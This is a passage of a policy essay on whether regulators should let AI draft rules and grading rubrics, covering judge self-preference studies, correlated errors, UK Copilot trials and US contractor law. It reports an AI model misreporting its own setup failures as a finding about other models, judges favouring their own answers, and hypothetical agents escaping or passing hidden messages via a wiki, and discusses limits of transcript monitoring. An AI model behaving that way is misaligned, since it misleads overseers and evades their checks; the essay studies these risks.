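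The official who has to define a serious AI incident would probably recognise this experience. Suppose she asks a model to summarise incident reports and writes a rubric for the summaries that rewards brevity and accuracy. After reading a dozen, she finds one that accurately describes an agent's failed escape as "no impact", and realises that she also wants summaries to include what could have happened. She couldn't easily have written that criterion before seeing the summary.

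If one model writes the rubric and another applies it, the institution loses practice in writing criteria. It also loses the main occasion for discovering that a criterion is missing, which is when a person grades work against the rubric. Judges make a similar discovery when they find that an opinion "won't write", except that a grader learns by reading work produced by other people or models.

RubricBench complicates the argument, because its annotators wrote criteria that worked well without seeing the answers. Zhang and colleagues hid the answers to stop annotators from tailoring the criteria to an answer they liked, a real risk when criteria change during grading. Most of the requests were also fairly familiar. A careful person can work out in advance that a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks. It would have been much harder to foresee that AI agents might take over a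 dormant wiki and use it to pass messages. Grading is therefore probably most valuable where AI behaviour is new, which is also where regulators have the least experience.

### When a model grades its own work

Early studies of model judges found that they tend to favour their own output, which researchers call self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked this to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. A comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a forum post about that study, suggests a simpler mechanism. The judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the results, so if it makes the same mistake twice, it will mark its own mistake correct.

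One might expect precise yes-or-no criteria to solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models and criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a given test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. Their measure is

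self-preference ratio = wrongly passed share for the judge's own answers ÷ average wrongly passed share for unrelated models' answers

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failed outputs and 10% of other models' failed outputs has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means it wrongly passes both at the same rate, even if that rate is high.

On programming problems, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right. It was probably this high partly because GPT-5 made very few mistakes about other models' code. A strong model's errors might also be harder to spot, but when the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 for all but the easiest answers. A judge can therefore be very accurate overall and still be unreliable about one developer's model, which may be the model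 that developer is trying to assess.

The pattern was much weaker for simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, where only two judges showed a statistically significant bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) similarly found little or no bias when four models revised text to meet instructions that could be checked.

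On HealthBench, which contains more subjective criteria, six of the twelve models favoured themselves and four were harder on themselves than on others, compared with the majority verdict of five judges. GPT-5 gave itself about four to five extra points out of 100, and one small model gave itself nearly eleven, which is enough to change a ranking of similar models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. Using several judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

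Better models don't necessarily judge their own work more fairly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step favored their own answers, though less so when the researchers gave all the answers a uniform style. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

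Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, yet a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of newer versions of both models and four others, none of which met Epoch's standard for employees. A company that asked such a model whether it was ready to replace staff could easily get the wrong answer, because the model may not recognise its own mistakes.

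Most of this research is about applying criteria, not writing them. A rubric written by a model might favour that model's answers even when the judge is fair, because the criteria could reward whatever the model tends to do well.

### When the rubric and the answer leave out the same thing

*Support Vector Rubrics* instructs the model to sketch a strong answer before writing criteria. If the model would leave the ambulance out of its own answer, it may also leave it out of the sketch, and the rubric will then have no criterion for it. This is correlated error, in which two models, or the same model in two roles, tend to make the same mistake on the same cases.

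Suppose a model answers 100 questions and leaves out a vital point in ten of them. A second model writes a rubric for each question and forgets the vital point in ten of the 100 rubrics. An answer that omits the point passes only if its rubric omits it too:

bad answers that pass = number of bad answers × chance that the rubric has the same gap

If the model that writes the rubric and the model that answers make unrelated omissions, the rubric has a 10% chance of leaving out what a bad answer leaves out, and one bad answer in ten passes. If the rubric has the same omission in 60% of the bad cases, six in ten pass.

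| | Unrelated omissions | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that omit the vital point | 10 | 10 |
| Rubrics that omit it | 10 | 10 |
| Cases where both omit it | 1 | 6 |
| Answers that pass | 91 | 96 |

An auditor who counted missing criteria would find ten incomplete rubrics either way. The model with the shared blind spot would appear better, with a pass rate of 96% instead of 91%, because the rubrics caught fewer of its mistakes. Adding a second rubric with unrelated gaps would cut the six undetected omissions to fewer than one on average, but a second rubric with the same blind spot would catch none of them.

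The 60% figure is invented because no known study has measured how often a model's rubric and its answers omit the same points. There is good evidence that models share errors more generally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. With four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. The paper found that models shared more of their errors when they came from the same developer, were built on the same base architecture, or were individually more accurate.

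This may be partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, particularly to a model that nearly understands the question. People share that kind of mistake too. Goel and colleagues, who also studied model similarity in 2025, used a measure that accounts for agreement on right answers and the probability a model gave each option. Whatever the cause, neither model catches a mistake they both make.

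Choosing a judge from another company helps, but it isn't always clear which models are related. Pombal and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured models trained on text the judge had generated. Two models from different developers might therefore be more closely related than a buyer realises.

The survey of rubric research found that rubrics from the same model are consistent with one another but differ considerably between models. This is one reason for optimism, because an official could have several models write criteria for the same task and look closely at any criterion that appears on only one list. The comparison could expose some omissions, but not those that all the models share. The seven judges in RubricBench trailed the human rubrics by similar margins, which could mean that they missed the same criteria but doesn't prove it.

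### What AI companies disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, explains how the company arrived at it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude studied how people and AI had done these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated each task was.

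Claude used a rating scale from Epoch AI, an outside group, rather than inventing its own. It rated how much AI had done, not how well. Evidence of self-preference therefore doesn't show that 26% is too high. Claude might give itself too much credit, or too little if the work records leave out much of what AI agents do.

A human check would take fairly little work. If people rated a random 150 of the tasks and found that Claude had led about a quarter of them, the margin of error would be roughly seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large mistake. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its data and have them monitor such figures.

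The same disclosure covers Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. Each week, the monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts for further examination and sends people the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. Reading all 100,000 would be impractical, so some filter is necessary. But the criteria for "highest priority" largely determine what human overseers learn about the agents. If those criteria miss a new kind of misbehaviour, reviewers could review their 50 transcripts carefully every week without finding it.

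Self-preference is a more direct concern when a model rates its own success. For a January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including how successful Claude had been. Anthropic disclosed this method, so readers can allow for possible bias. No company is known to have disclosed what share of its training criteria a model wrote, or how many of them a person has read.

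### Using disagreement to improve a definition

Models can also help people find faults in human standards. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how the company used GPT-4 to develop and apply its content policies. Experts write a policy and choose examples that might violate it, such as a request for advice on stealing a car. GPT-4 labels the examples according to the policy, and the experts compare its labels with human ones. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy's definitions and rewrite them. According to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, they repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI says the method cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

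The official could test her harm-based definition the same way. She and a model would each label the five events from the earlier example. If she marks the unlawful refusal of benefits as serious and the model doesn't, the model may have read "harm" as physical injury, as some companies might. She can then rewrite the definition before anyone has to report under it. Even a misreading can show where the wording is unclear, so the model doesn't need to be a better judge than she is. When OpenAI announced the method, GPT-4 was still less accurate than experienced moderators, though better than people with light training, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*.

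This process gives the experts practice at work that RubricBench suggests models do poorly. They choose the examples, make their own judgments and decide what the policy should mean. If the agency later lets a second model supply the "human" labels to save time, the official will see only the cases where the two models disagree.

Even when a person labels the examples, her disagreements with the model reveal ambiguities in a definition better than they reveal omissions. If none of the examples involves a failed escape, she and the model can agree on every case even though the definition leaves out near misses.

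## Could AI drafting strengthen oversight instead?

Experts get extra practice at judging when they compare their own labels with a model's. Optimists hope for similar gains across policy work, where help with drafting could give officials more time to think, more alternatives to choose from and criticism whenever they want it. The case is strongest for overseers who are short of staff, because they often couldn't produce a careful draft themselves.

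### The draft a regulator would otherwise get

Suppose the official has two colleagues and a month to define "serious AI incident", along with all her other work. Without AI, she might adapt text that an AI company's lobbyist has sent her, much as legislators with few staff copy model bills. Or she might publish nothing and leave companies to decide what to report. If an AI draft replaces the lobbyist's, she may lose no drafting practice. If she would otherwise have published nothing, she gets to work on a question she would have ignored.

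Regulators are short of staff. The European AI Office had 36 people in its enforcement unit when its powers took effect, and the companies they oversee can afford far more lawyers. The economist James Broughel notes in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that the biggest regulated firms have long dominated public comments on American rules. He cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who calls it "information capture" when well-funded parties submit so much technical material that others can't keep up. A model that reads all of it in an afternoon would help officials more than companies, which could always pay people to read it. A 2024 essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues that governments have lost capacity since the internet arrived and that AI will have to be part of reversing the decline.

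However, if a regulator of AI uses a model's draft in place of a lobbyist's, the model may come from a company she regulates. Nobody has shown that models write softer rules for their makers. But people who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, mostly without noticing, so she would be unwise to rely on spotting a slant herself. She could compare drafts from several companies' models, but those drafts could share a slant because all of the companies would benefit from light reporting duties.

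Understaffed agencies may also be the worst at using AI. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, expects the biggest gains at institutions that can already define problems, coordinate and hold people to account, and thinks institutions that can't "will simply automate their dysfunction more quickly". She also warns that agencies which outsource their technology tend to let vendors decide what problem it should solve. An official who doesn't know what she wants from an incident definition could likewise let a model decide what problem the definition should solve.

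### From composing to questioning

*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes how AI might improve policy work. Officials would edit a model's first drafts, choose from its long lists of options and ask it for feedback on their own ideas. They would add knowledge that models tend to lack, such as how hospital staff really respond to a new target, and question the trade-offs hidden in a draft, as ministers and senior officials already question the advice they receive. This would make questioning a text a more important skill than writing one.

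The official could ask a model for five definitions of a serious incident, each with a different starting point, and ask which event each definition handles worst. She would probably have both the harm and the conduct wording within minutes. After writing her own version, she could ask the model to attack it as a company lawyer looking for a reason not to report. The model can do this after every revision, whereas a busy colleague might do it once. She could spend the time saved on routine text choosing between the definitions. That would be valuable if judgment is a finite resource, as Wood and Rebera (2026) suggest in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper mainly about military AI.

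Some of the earlier evidence supports this view. British departments keep their own judgment even though specialists write the clauses, and the two programmers with the highest quiz scores had let the chatbot write the code first and then asked it questions.

But asking good questions takes knowledge, as Toyota's engineers found when they bought electronics. A model can also suggest questions, but it may miss the same problems when criticizing a draft as it did when writing it. The Institute for Government adds that models tend to give standard answers unless users push them, which is a drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI policy.

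The Institute for Government also acknowledges that AI makes expertise both more important and harder to acquire. Somebody has to know enough to challenge a plausible draft, but junior officials have traditionally built their expertise by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, which is the work that models do fastest. No known study has tested whether people who have only questioned drafts become as good at challenging them as people who once wrote them.

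### What British officials gained from an AI assistant

In the largest published trial in government, which ran from October to December 2024, twelve UK organisations gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The largest savings came from drafting documents, and 82% of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot.

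If the 36 people in the European AI Office's enforcement unit saved as much time, they would gain about 470 working days a year, roughly the work of two more colleagues. That would help, but much less than the 38 people the Office was adding. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the saving might be much larger now.

The 26 minutes is also a rough figure. The Government Digital Service surveyed users near the end of the trial, and the 7,115 who answered estimated how much time they saved by choosing from a set of ranges. The average uses the middle of each range. There was no comparison group, and nobody assessed the work. Policy teams had particular trouble with nuance and with sources that contained conflicting opinions, which make up much of what a regulator has to read.

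Two departments later published evaluations that also covered quality. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026), in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues without a licence, allowing for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

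This is better evidence than the larger trial produced, but the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. Staff also rated the quality of their own work. Röttger and colleagues showed that people can be happy with an AI text that misrepresents them, so a writer's satisfaction is weak evidence that a policy has no gaps.

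For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade watched a few people work and scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Average time with Copilot | Average time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
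| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

People with Copilot summarised reports better and in less than a third of the time (first row), which is encouraging for an overloaded regulator. They also made slides faster, but the slides were much less accurate, which is a reason for caution. Only six people with Copilot and five without took part, so differences in their skills could explain any of these results. Nobody drafted a policy, and in interviews, staff in legal and policy roles said the assistant was less suited to their work, although it helped with simple tasks.

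The department also asked users to keep a diary of their Copilot use for a week. They recorded 82 brainstorming tasks, with an initial estimate of 2.1 hours saved per task on average. That fell to half an hour after the evaluators counted the time as a loss if the person hadn't used the output or wouldn't have done the task without Copilot. The adjustment makes sense for measuring productivity, but when the concern is oversight, an official who explores alternatives only because it has become easy may be doing what the optimists hope for.

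A newer trial is unlikely to settle whether AI improves policy advice, because its main outcomes don't include the quality of that advice. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, which runs in Sri Lanka until September 2027, gives participants an AI tool that uses a library of research to answer questions and shows its sources. The main outcomes are attitudes to using evidence, views of AI tools and answers about working practices.

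### Where the saved time went

The Government Digital Service couldn't establish how people had spent the 26 minutes they saved. The Department for Work and Pensions asked the users who had saved time, and 89% said they had put it into other work tasks. About 60% said they had used some of it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. People could choose several answers, so these figures don't show how many minutes went to each use. Interviewees mentioned project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. These could all be more valuable than routine writing, but they needn't involve reading drafts more closely.

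One user was glad to no longer have to ask colleagues for help, because this saved the colleagues' time too. It probably did, but it also meant fewer conversations in which officials discover that what they know conflicts.

Australia's government ran a similar trial of Copilot. Its Digital Transformation Agency reports in *Evaluation findings* that around 40% of participants could move time to higher-value activities, and that quality improved less than efficiency. Checking and correcting the output took up some of the time saved. In one survey, 61% of managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's work, which would make it hard for them to give AI drafts extra checking.

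Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on the question. Some staff spent the time they saved on policy and strategy, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. None of these evaluations measured whether officials caught more flaws in policies.

### Ten policies or forty

The use of the freed time matters so much because an office can spend it on writing more policies or on reviewing each one more carefully. Suppose every draft contains one serious flaw, such as a definition that leaves out failed escapes, and reviewers repair every flaw they catch. Then

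flawed policies issued = number of policies × share of flaws that reviewers miss

The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the choice.

| How the office works | Policies written | Flaws caught | Flawed policies issued | Sound policies issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 80% | 2 | 8 |
| With AI, writing more | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| With AI, reviewing more | 10 | 90% | 1 | 9 |

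The same tool leads to ten times as many flawed policies in the second row and half as many in the third. To issue 40 policies with only two flawed ones, the reviewers would have to catch 95% of the flaws while spending less time on each draft. Alternatively, if the model wrote better drafts and only one in ten had a serious flaw, the reviewers could catch half of the flaws and the office would still issue only two flawed policies out of 40.

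An understaffed regulator might still defend the approach in the second row, because it also produces 20 sound policies instead of eight. Even a flawed policy can help, since a definition that covers deaths but misses failed escapes is better than no reporting duty at all. But the approach is a poor choice if companies treat the flawed definition as permission to stay silent, or if a court strikes the rule down and the agency has to start again.

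The result in the third row isn't guaranteed either, because rereading a draft may never reveal an omission. Reviewers would do better to spend the extra hours testing a definition against real events or talking to people who run AI tests. The 90% figure depends on the office still having people who know how to do this.

Managers may also push an office towards volume. The US Transportation Department's target of 30 days from idea to complete draft rewards speed, and nobody has published a matching target for flaws caught. Lewis describes how people have to fetch federal retirement files by hand from underground storage in Pennsylvania. Software that reads the scanned files faster would barely shorten the process, because retrieval is the slow step. Careful review could similarly become the slow step in rulemaking, and a manager under pressure might shorten it.

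### Better agencies or better-looking reasons?

In 2026, Broughel and the legal scholar Nick Caputo debated whether agencies would use AI well. Caputo describes bureaucracy as society's way of "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and expects AI to improve all four. He also thinks AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise. For example, an agency with good AI could show how it dealt with every objection to its definition of a serious incident, and outsiders could search the whole record instead of sampling it.

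Broughel doubts that the record contains the real reasons. He thinks the public process is largely a formality and that officials mostly shape decisions elsewhere. Suppose the agency drops near misses from its definition because AI companies complained privately about the cost. A model can still write a thorough justification about legal clarity and reply to every comment. Broughel objects that Caputo describes what an agency can produce with better tools but leaves out what its officials are trying to achieve. If their incentives stay the same, AI may make the government busier and its justifications look better without improving its decisions.

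In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to oversee agencies directly, which might change those incentives. An outside group could use a model to compare the final definition with thousands of submissions and find that the definition closely follows one company's wording. Journalists and judges could then ask about the similarity, although the comparison couldn't reveal unrecorded conversations. Caputo accepts that a more capable government may not be more accountable and that legal reforms are probably necessary.

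The US health department's grant criteria support parts of both positions. The department reused much of the language that a court had struck down. Its officials knew the objections, so better analysis would hardly have helped them, which is Broughel's point about incentives. But outsiders sued and a second judge blocked the policy, so scrutiny worked when somebody had the power to act on it. AI might make such challenges cheaper to prepare. It would help less where agencies delete their prompts within a week, as the Transportation Department's policy allows.

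Broughel also worries about the comments that agencies receive from the public. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write rules, almost all said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and perhaps a lawyer's time, so an agency could assume that the sender had a stake in the rule and something to say. AI can produce expert-sounding comments with almost no effort or expense. Mass-produced comments were a problem even before language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 decision about internet regulation were fabricated.

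Broughel compares this to economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. If agencies start giving less weight to every polished comment, engineers who know about failed escapes may decide writing to the regulator is a waste of time.

An official can check some comments by following up on what they report. If an engineer's letter describes an AI system's failed attempt to escape during a particular test, the official can ask the company about it, however many AI-generated letters arrive the same day. A model could help her find the engineer's letter among thousands.

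## Which deliberations should stay human?

No regulator has time to write everything itself, so an agency that uses AI has to choose what its people will still draft. The US government has long had to decide, similarly, which work to give contractors. Its rules for doing so are a useful starting point, although they are meant mainly to keep officials in charge, not to preserve their skills.

### Where US law draws the line for contractors

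Federal agencies may not contract out an "inherently governmental function", which a 1998 law defines as one so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it. *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), guidance from the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy, gives two tests. A function qualifies if it uses the sovereign powers of the United States, such as arresting a suspect. It also qualifies if it commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless existing policy already limits the choice and officials oversee it. The letter lists deciding what a regulation contains as an inherently governmental function.

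Other tasks are only "closely associated" with these functions. Contractors may do them, but agencies must first consider using their own staff and must supervise any contractors more closely. They include drafting policy documents, analysing options and helping to develop regulations. ACUS applied the distinction to rulemaking in its Recommendation 2022-1 and also asked agencies to disclose a contractor's role in such tasks. Kazia Nowacki, an attorney at ACUS, writes in an essay about the recommendation that approving a final rule, for example, is inherently governmental, while drafting its text or preamble is closely associated.

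The law therefore reserves the decision for officials but lets contractors do the writing. A contractor could write every word of a definition of "serious AI incident", as long as an official decided what it should cover. However, contractors may not draft testimony to Congress or replies to auditors. An earlier version of the policy explained that their involvement in such sensitive documents could look like private influence. That reason is unrelated to the value of writing for thinking, but the exception shows that the government can reserve writing for officials too.

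OFPP also said that contractors should not do work "so close to a final agency product" that it pre-empts the officials' judgment. Officials need enough time and expertise to evaluate the work independently, and if they lack either, the agency may have to do the work itself. If a contractor wrote a complete rule and an overloaded official approved it between meetings, the arrangement would probably fail this test.

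The examples have since become less clear. The procurement rules used to list determining the "content and application" of regulations as inherently governmental. In the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten version that agencies now use, that example covers only application. Determining agency policy is still reserved for the government and the list is not exhaustive, so contractors probably still can't decide what a rule contains. The FAR Council (2026), which writes these rules, has proposed making the rewrite permanent.

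Two less noticed provisions matter more for overseeing AI. Government officials must approve the criteria for evaluating bids on government contracts, so under US law, some rubrics are already considered too important for contractors to approve. OFPP also tells agencies to keep enough work in-house to build knowledge and skills, which directly addresses the worry that an institution may lose the competence to supervise work it no longer does.

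However, these rules probably don't cover most AI drafting, because they apply to contracts for services. When an official uses licensed software, a federal employee is formally doing the work. An agency could therefore let a model write a rule with less supervision than it would have to give a contractor.

### The case for a stricter line

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how agencies make rules, may impose stronger limits, since it lets courts strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" rules. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the Act plausibly requires substantive human involvement.

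Ascher and Lewis base part of their argument on cases about mathematical models. An agency that bases a rule on such a model has to explain and defend the model's assumptions, so they argue that an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked it. The Act also requires agencies to consider the relevant material before acting, and Ascher and Lewis doubt that an official who rubber-stamps an AI draft has done so. They cite DOGE's plan, which allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second per public comment. At that rate, 50,000 comments would get about eight minutes, compared with the 22 hours that experts spent checking a similar number in Britain.

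The argument is much weaker when an official reads an AI draft closely, changes it and adopts the reasons as her own. Ascher and Lewis leave such cases open and accept that pure rubber-stamping may prove unrealistic. DOGE's former general counsel, whom they quote, expects human lawyers and policy experts to keep doing substantial work. A post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment suggests that AI use alone is unlikely to make a judge reject a rule, although it might sway a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons.

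Judges also review one rule at a time. They can ask whether officials reasoned about that rule, but not whether the agency will still have anyone able to reason about a rule in ten years. Even a strict reading of the Act would therefore protect the agency's competence only indirectly.

Dooling thinks officials must write their own reasons, a requirement that would be stricter than the contractor rules. Dooling and Potter had already warned that heavy reliance on contractors could itself violate the Act.

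In the abstract of Dooling's newest paper, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Dooling accepts that outside helpers can legitimately aid rulemaking but insists that "policy decisions are human terrain". Dooling also explains why limits on AI may be hard to enforce. Anyone challenging an AI-written rule first has to know that AI wrote it, but agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and readers may not be able to tell. Courts also usually presume that officials did their jobs properly, a presumption Dooling thinks made more sense when people could assume that agencies wrote their own rules.

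One response is to ask agencies to disclose their use of AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes how his organisation, Governing for Impact, used a public comment to ask the federal personnel office whether AI had helped with a proposed rule. It also asked for the prompts and outputs, and how staff had checked them. Ascher thinks agencies are probably obliged to give such requests a reasoned reply, though he doubts that current law requires them to disclose every use.

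The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wants to keep AI out of rulemaking altogether. Because agencies already use it, the group also supports fallback measures such as comprehensive human verification. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) explains that even setting the scope of a rule takes moral judgment, such as how much to value clean air and other benefits that are hard to price. This is a good reason to leave such judgments to officials, whom the public can hold responsible, however capable models become.

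Much of the rest of Skerry's case depends on AI making mistakes. She compares AI to predictive text on a smartphone, which greatly understates what current models can do. An objection that models get facts wrong weakens as the models improve. A complete ban would also stop an agency from using AI to find references to repealed laws, and it's hard to see what judgment anyone would lose by using it for that.

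### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Many people who know rulemaking well would accept AI drafts if staff review them. In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, Silver draws on more than 12 years at the US consumer finance regulator. He thinks AI can write a first draft of a regulation's text, sort comments and write most of a template report on what small businesses think. The agency received more than 1.4 million comments on a payday lending rule he worked on, and needed what he calls an army of contractors to process them.

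Silver would not delegate to AI the arguments among staff, leaders and other offices about which options to choose, partly because some of what they know has never been written down. This protects much of the deliberation that matters. But if AI writes the first draft before those arguments take place, people may argue only about the options in the draft.

Ascher proposes a more precise test in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Agencies should not use AI for a task if checking the output would take as much effort as doing the work, or more. In other words, a task passes only if

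cost of checking < cost of doing the work

If a model concludes that a rule is consistent with one earlier court decision, a lawyer can check this by reading the decision. If the model concludes that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedents, she has to look for any case it missed, which is most of the original job. Ascher also wants agencies to produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review, and to add senior reviewers where AI affects the substance of a rule.

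Taken literally, the test would rule out a lot of ordinary delegation. A senior lawyer can't confirm a junior's conclusion about all precedents without repeating the search, so she relies partly on the junior's record. Ascher suggests a similar check for comment summaries, which he considers a doubtful case. An agency could have a model summarise the comments on old rules and compare the results with its own analysis from the time. The agency would then know how reliable the model usually is, but not whether today's summary left out an important letter.

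In *AI-Generated Regulations*, Raso (2025) compared an AI-written final rule with the Transportation Department's real one. The AI's summaries of public comments were promising, but its policy recommendations seemed to depend more on how many people supported a position than on the quality of their evidence. It also explained the rule only briefly. Newer models can write a much fuller explanation, but that would take longer to check.

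Skerry uses almost the same reasoning as Ascher to oppose AI drafting. She expects that verifying everything a model relied on and looking for what it left out would usually take longer than having experts compile the evidence themselves. Neither has timed it. An agency could settle much of this disagreement by having some staff do a task and others check an AI version, then comparing the hours spent and the mistakes left.

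### What the test misses

How long checking takes depends on who does it. Suppose an experienced official needs ten hours to write a definition of a serious incident and two hours to check a model's draft properly. She can check it quickly because she has written such definitions before and immediately thinks to check for failed escapes. The task easily passes Ascher's test.

Her successor has only ever approved AI drafts. To check one equally well, she would have to study past incidents, find out how companies test their models and work out the alternatives. If that takes her 12 hours, the same task now fails the test, even though the model hasn't changed.

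The agency might not notice, because the successor can also read the draft for two hours, find nothing wrong and approve it. The recorded checking time would still be two hours, so the agency could repeat the test every year and keep concluding that AI saves eight hours per definition, even as its reviewers caught fewer and fewer errors.

Nobody has measured such a decline, and better software might make checking easier for everyone. But an agency that relies on skilled checkers should at least count what it costs to keep them skilled:

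cost of checking + cost of keeping people able to check < cost of doing the work

Suppose the agency needs 20 definitions a year. The experienced official would need 200 hours to write them all but only 40 to check AI drafts, so AI would save her 160 hours. If she writes four herself to stay in practice and checks the other 16, she spends 72 hours and still saves 128, so the practice uses up only a fifth of the saving. If the agency needs just one definition a year, however, AI saves eight hours at most, and she gets no practice unless she writes that one herself. Rare and important texts are therefore poor candidates for delegation.

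These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether four definitions a year would be enough to keep the skill.

### Five criteria for human drafting

The contractor rules consider who makes a choice, while Ascher's test considers how hard the result is to check. An agency needs to think about both, and about who will do the checking later. Five questions can help it decide who should write the first version of a text:

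- **Does it settle values or definitions?** An official who approves a finished draft formally makes the decision, but reviewers tend to work within the terms of what they receive.
- **Does it set a standard for judging AI?** A model may share blind spots with the models under review, and its developer may have a stake in the result.
- **Would errors show late or never?** Companies will soon complain about an impossible deadline, but nobody may miss reports of failed escapes that were never required.
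- **Would it be hard to reverse?** An agency can revise informal guidance fairly quickly, but changing a final rule usually means going through the whole process again.
- **Does writing it train future overseers?** Some texts matter little by themselves but teach junior staff how to handle the ones that matter more.

An official should write the first draft of any text that settles values or definitions or sets a standard for AI, if mistakes in it would be noticed late or be hard to reverse. If the main benefit of human drafting is training, staff need to write only some of the texts. AI can draft the rest, with more review where a mistake could do more harm. An official makes the final decision in every case.

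A rough page stating the official's choice, the alternatives she rejected and her reasons may be enough for a first version. A model can find past incidents for her before she writes it and look for weaknesses afterwards. Dooling similarly suggests letting algorithms into people's loop instead of putting people into the algorithm's.

The table applies the criteria to eight typical tasks.

| Task | Settles values or definitions? | Sets a standard for AI? | Errors show late? | Hard to reverse? | Trains overseers? | Who writes the first version? |
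|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a "serious AI incident" in a rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Official |
| Choosing the main criteria for testing AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Official |
| Giving the reasons for a rule | Yes | Sometimes | Often | Yes | Yes | Official |
| Proposing a reporting deadline in informal guidance | Yes | No | No | No | Somewhat | AI can offer options |
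| Summarising public comments | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | AI, with staff summarising a share |
| Answering routine questions about a settled rule | No | No | Seldom | No | Yes, for new staff | AI, with juniors answering a share |
| Explaining a finished rule in plain language | No | No | Seldom | No | Somewhat | AI |
| Formatting a notice | No | No | No | No | No | AI |

Some of these answers are debatable and can change with the circumstances. Choosing between five and fifteen days to report an incident involves a value judgment, because a shorter deadline gives the regulator faster warning but costs companies more. AI can still propose the options if the deadline is set in informal guidance, because the agency can see from the first few reports whether companies can cope, and adjust the deadline. If the deadline is going into a statute, an official should write the first version.

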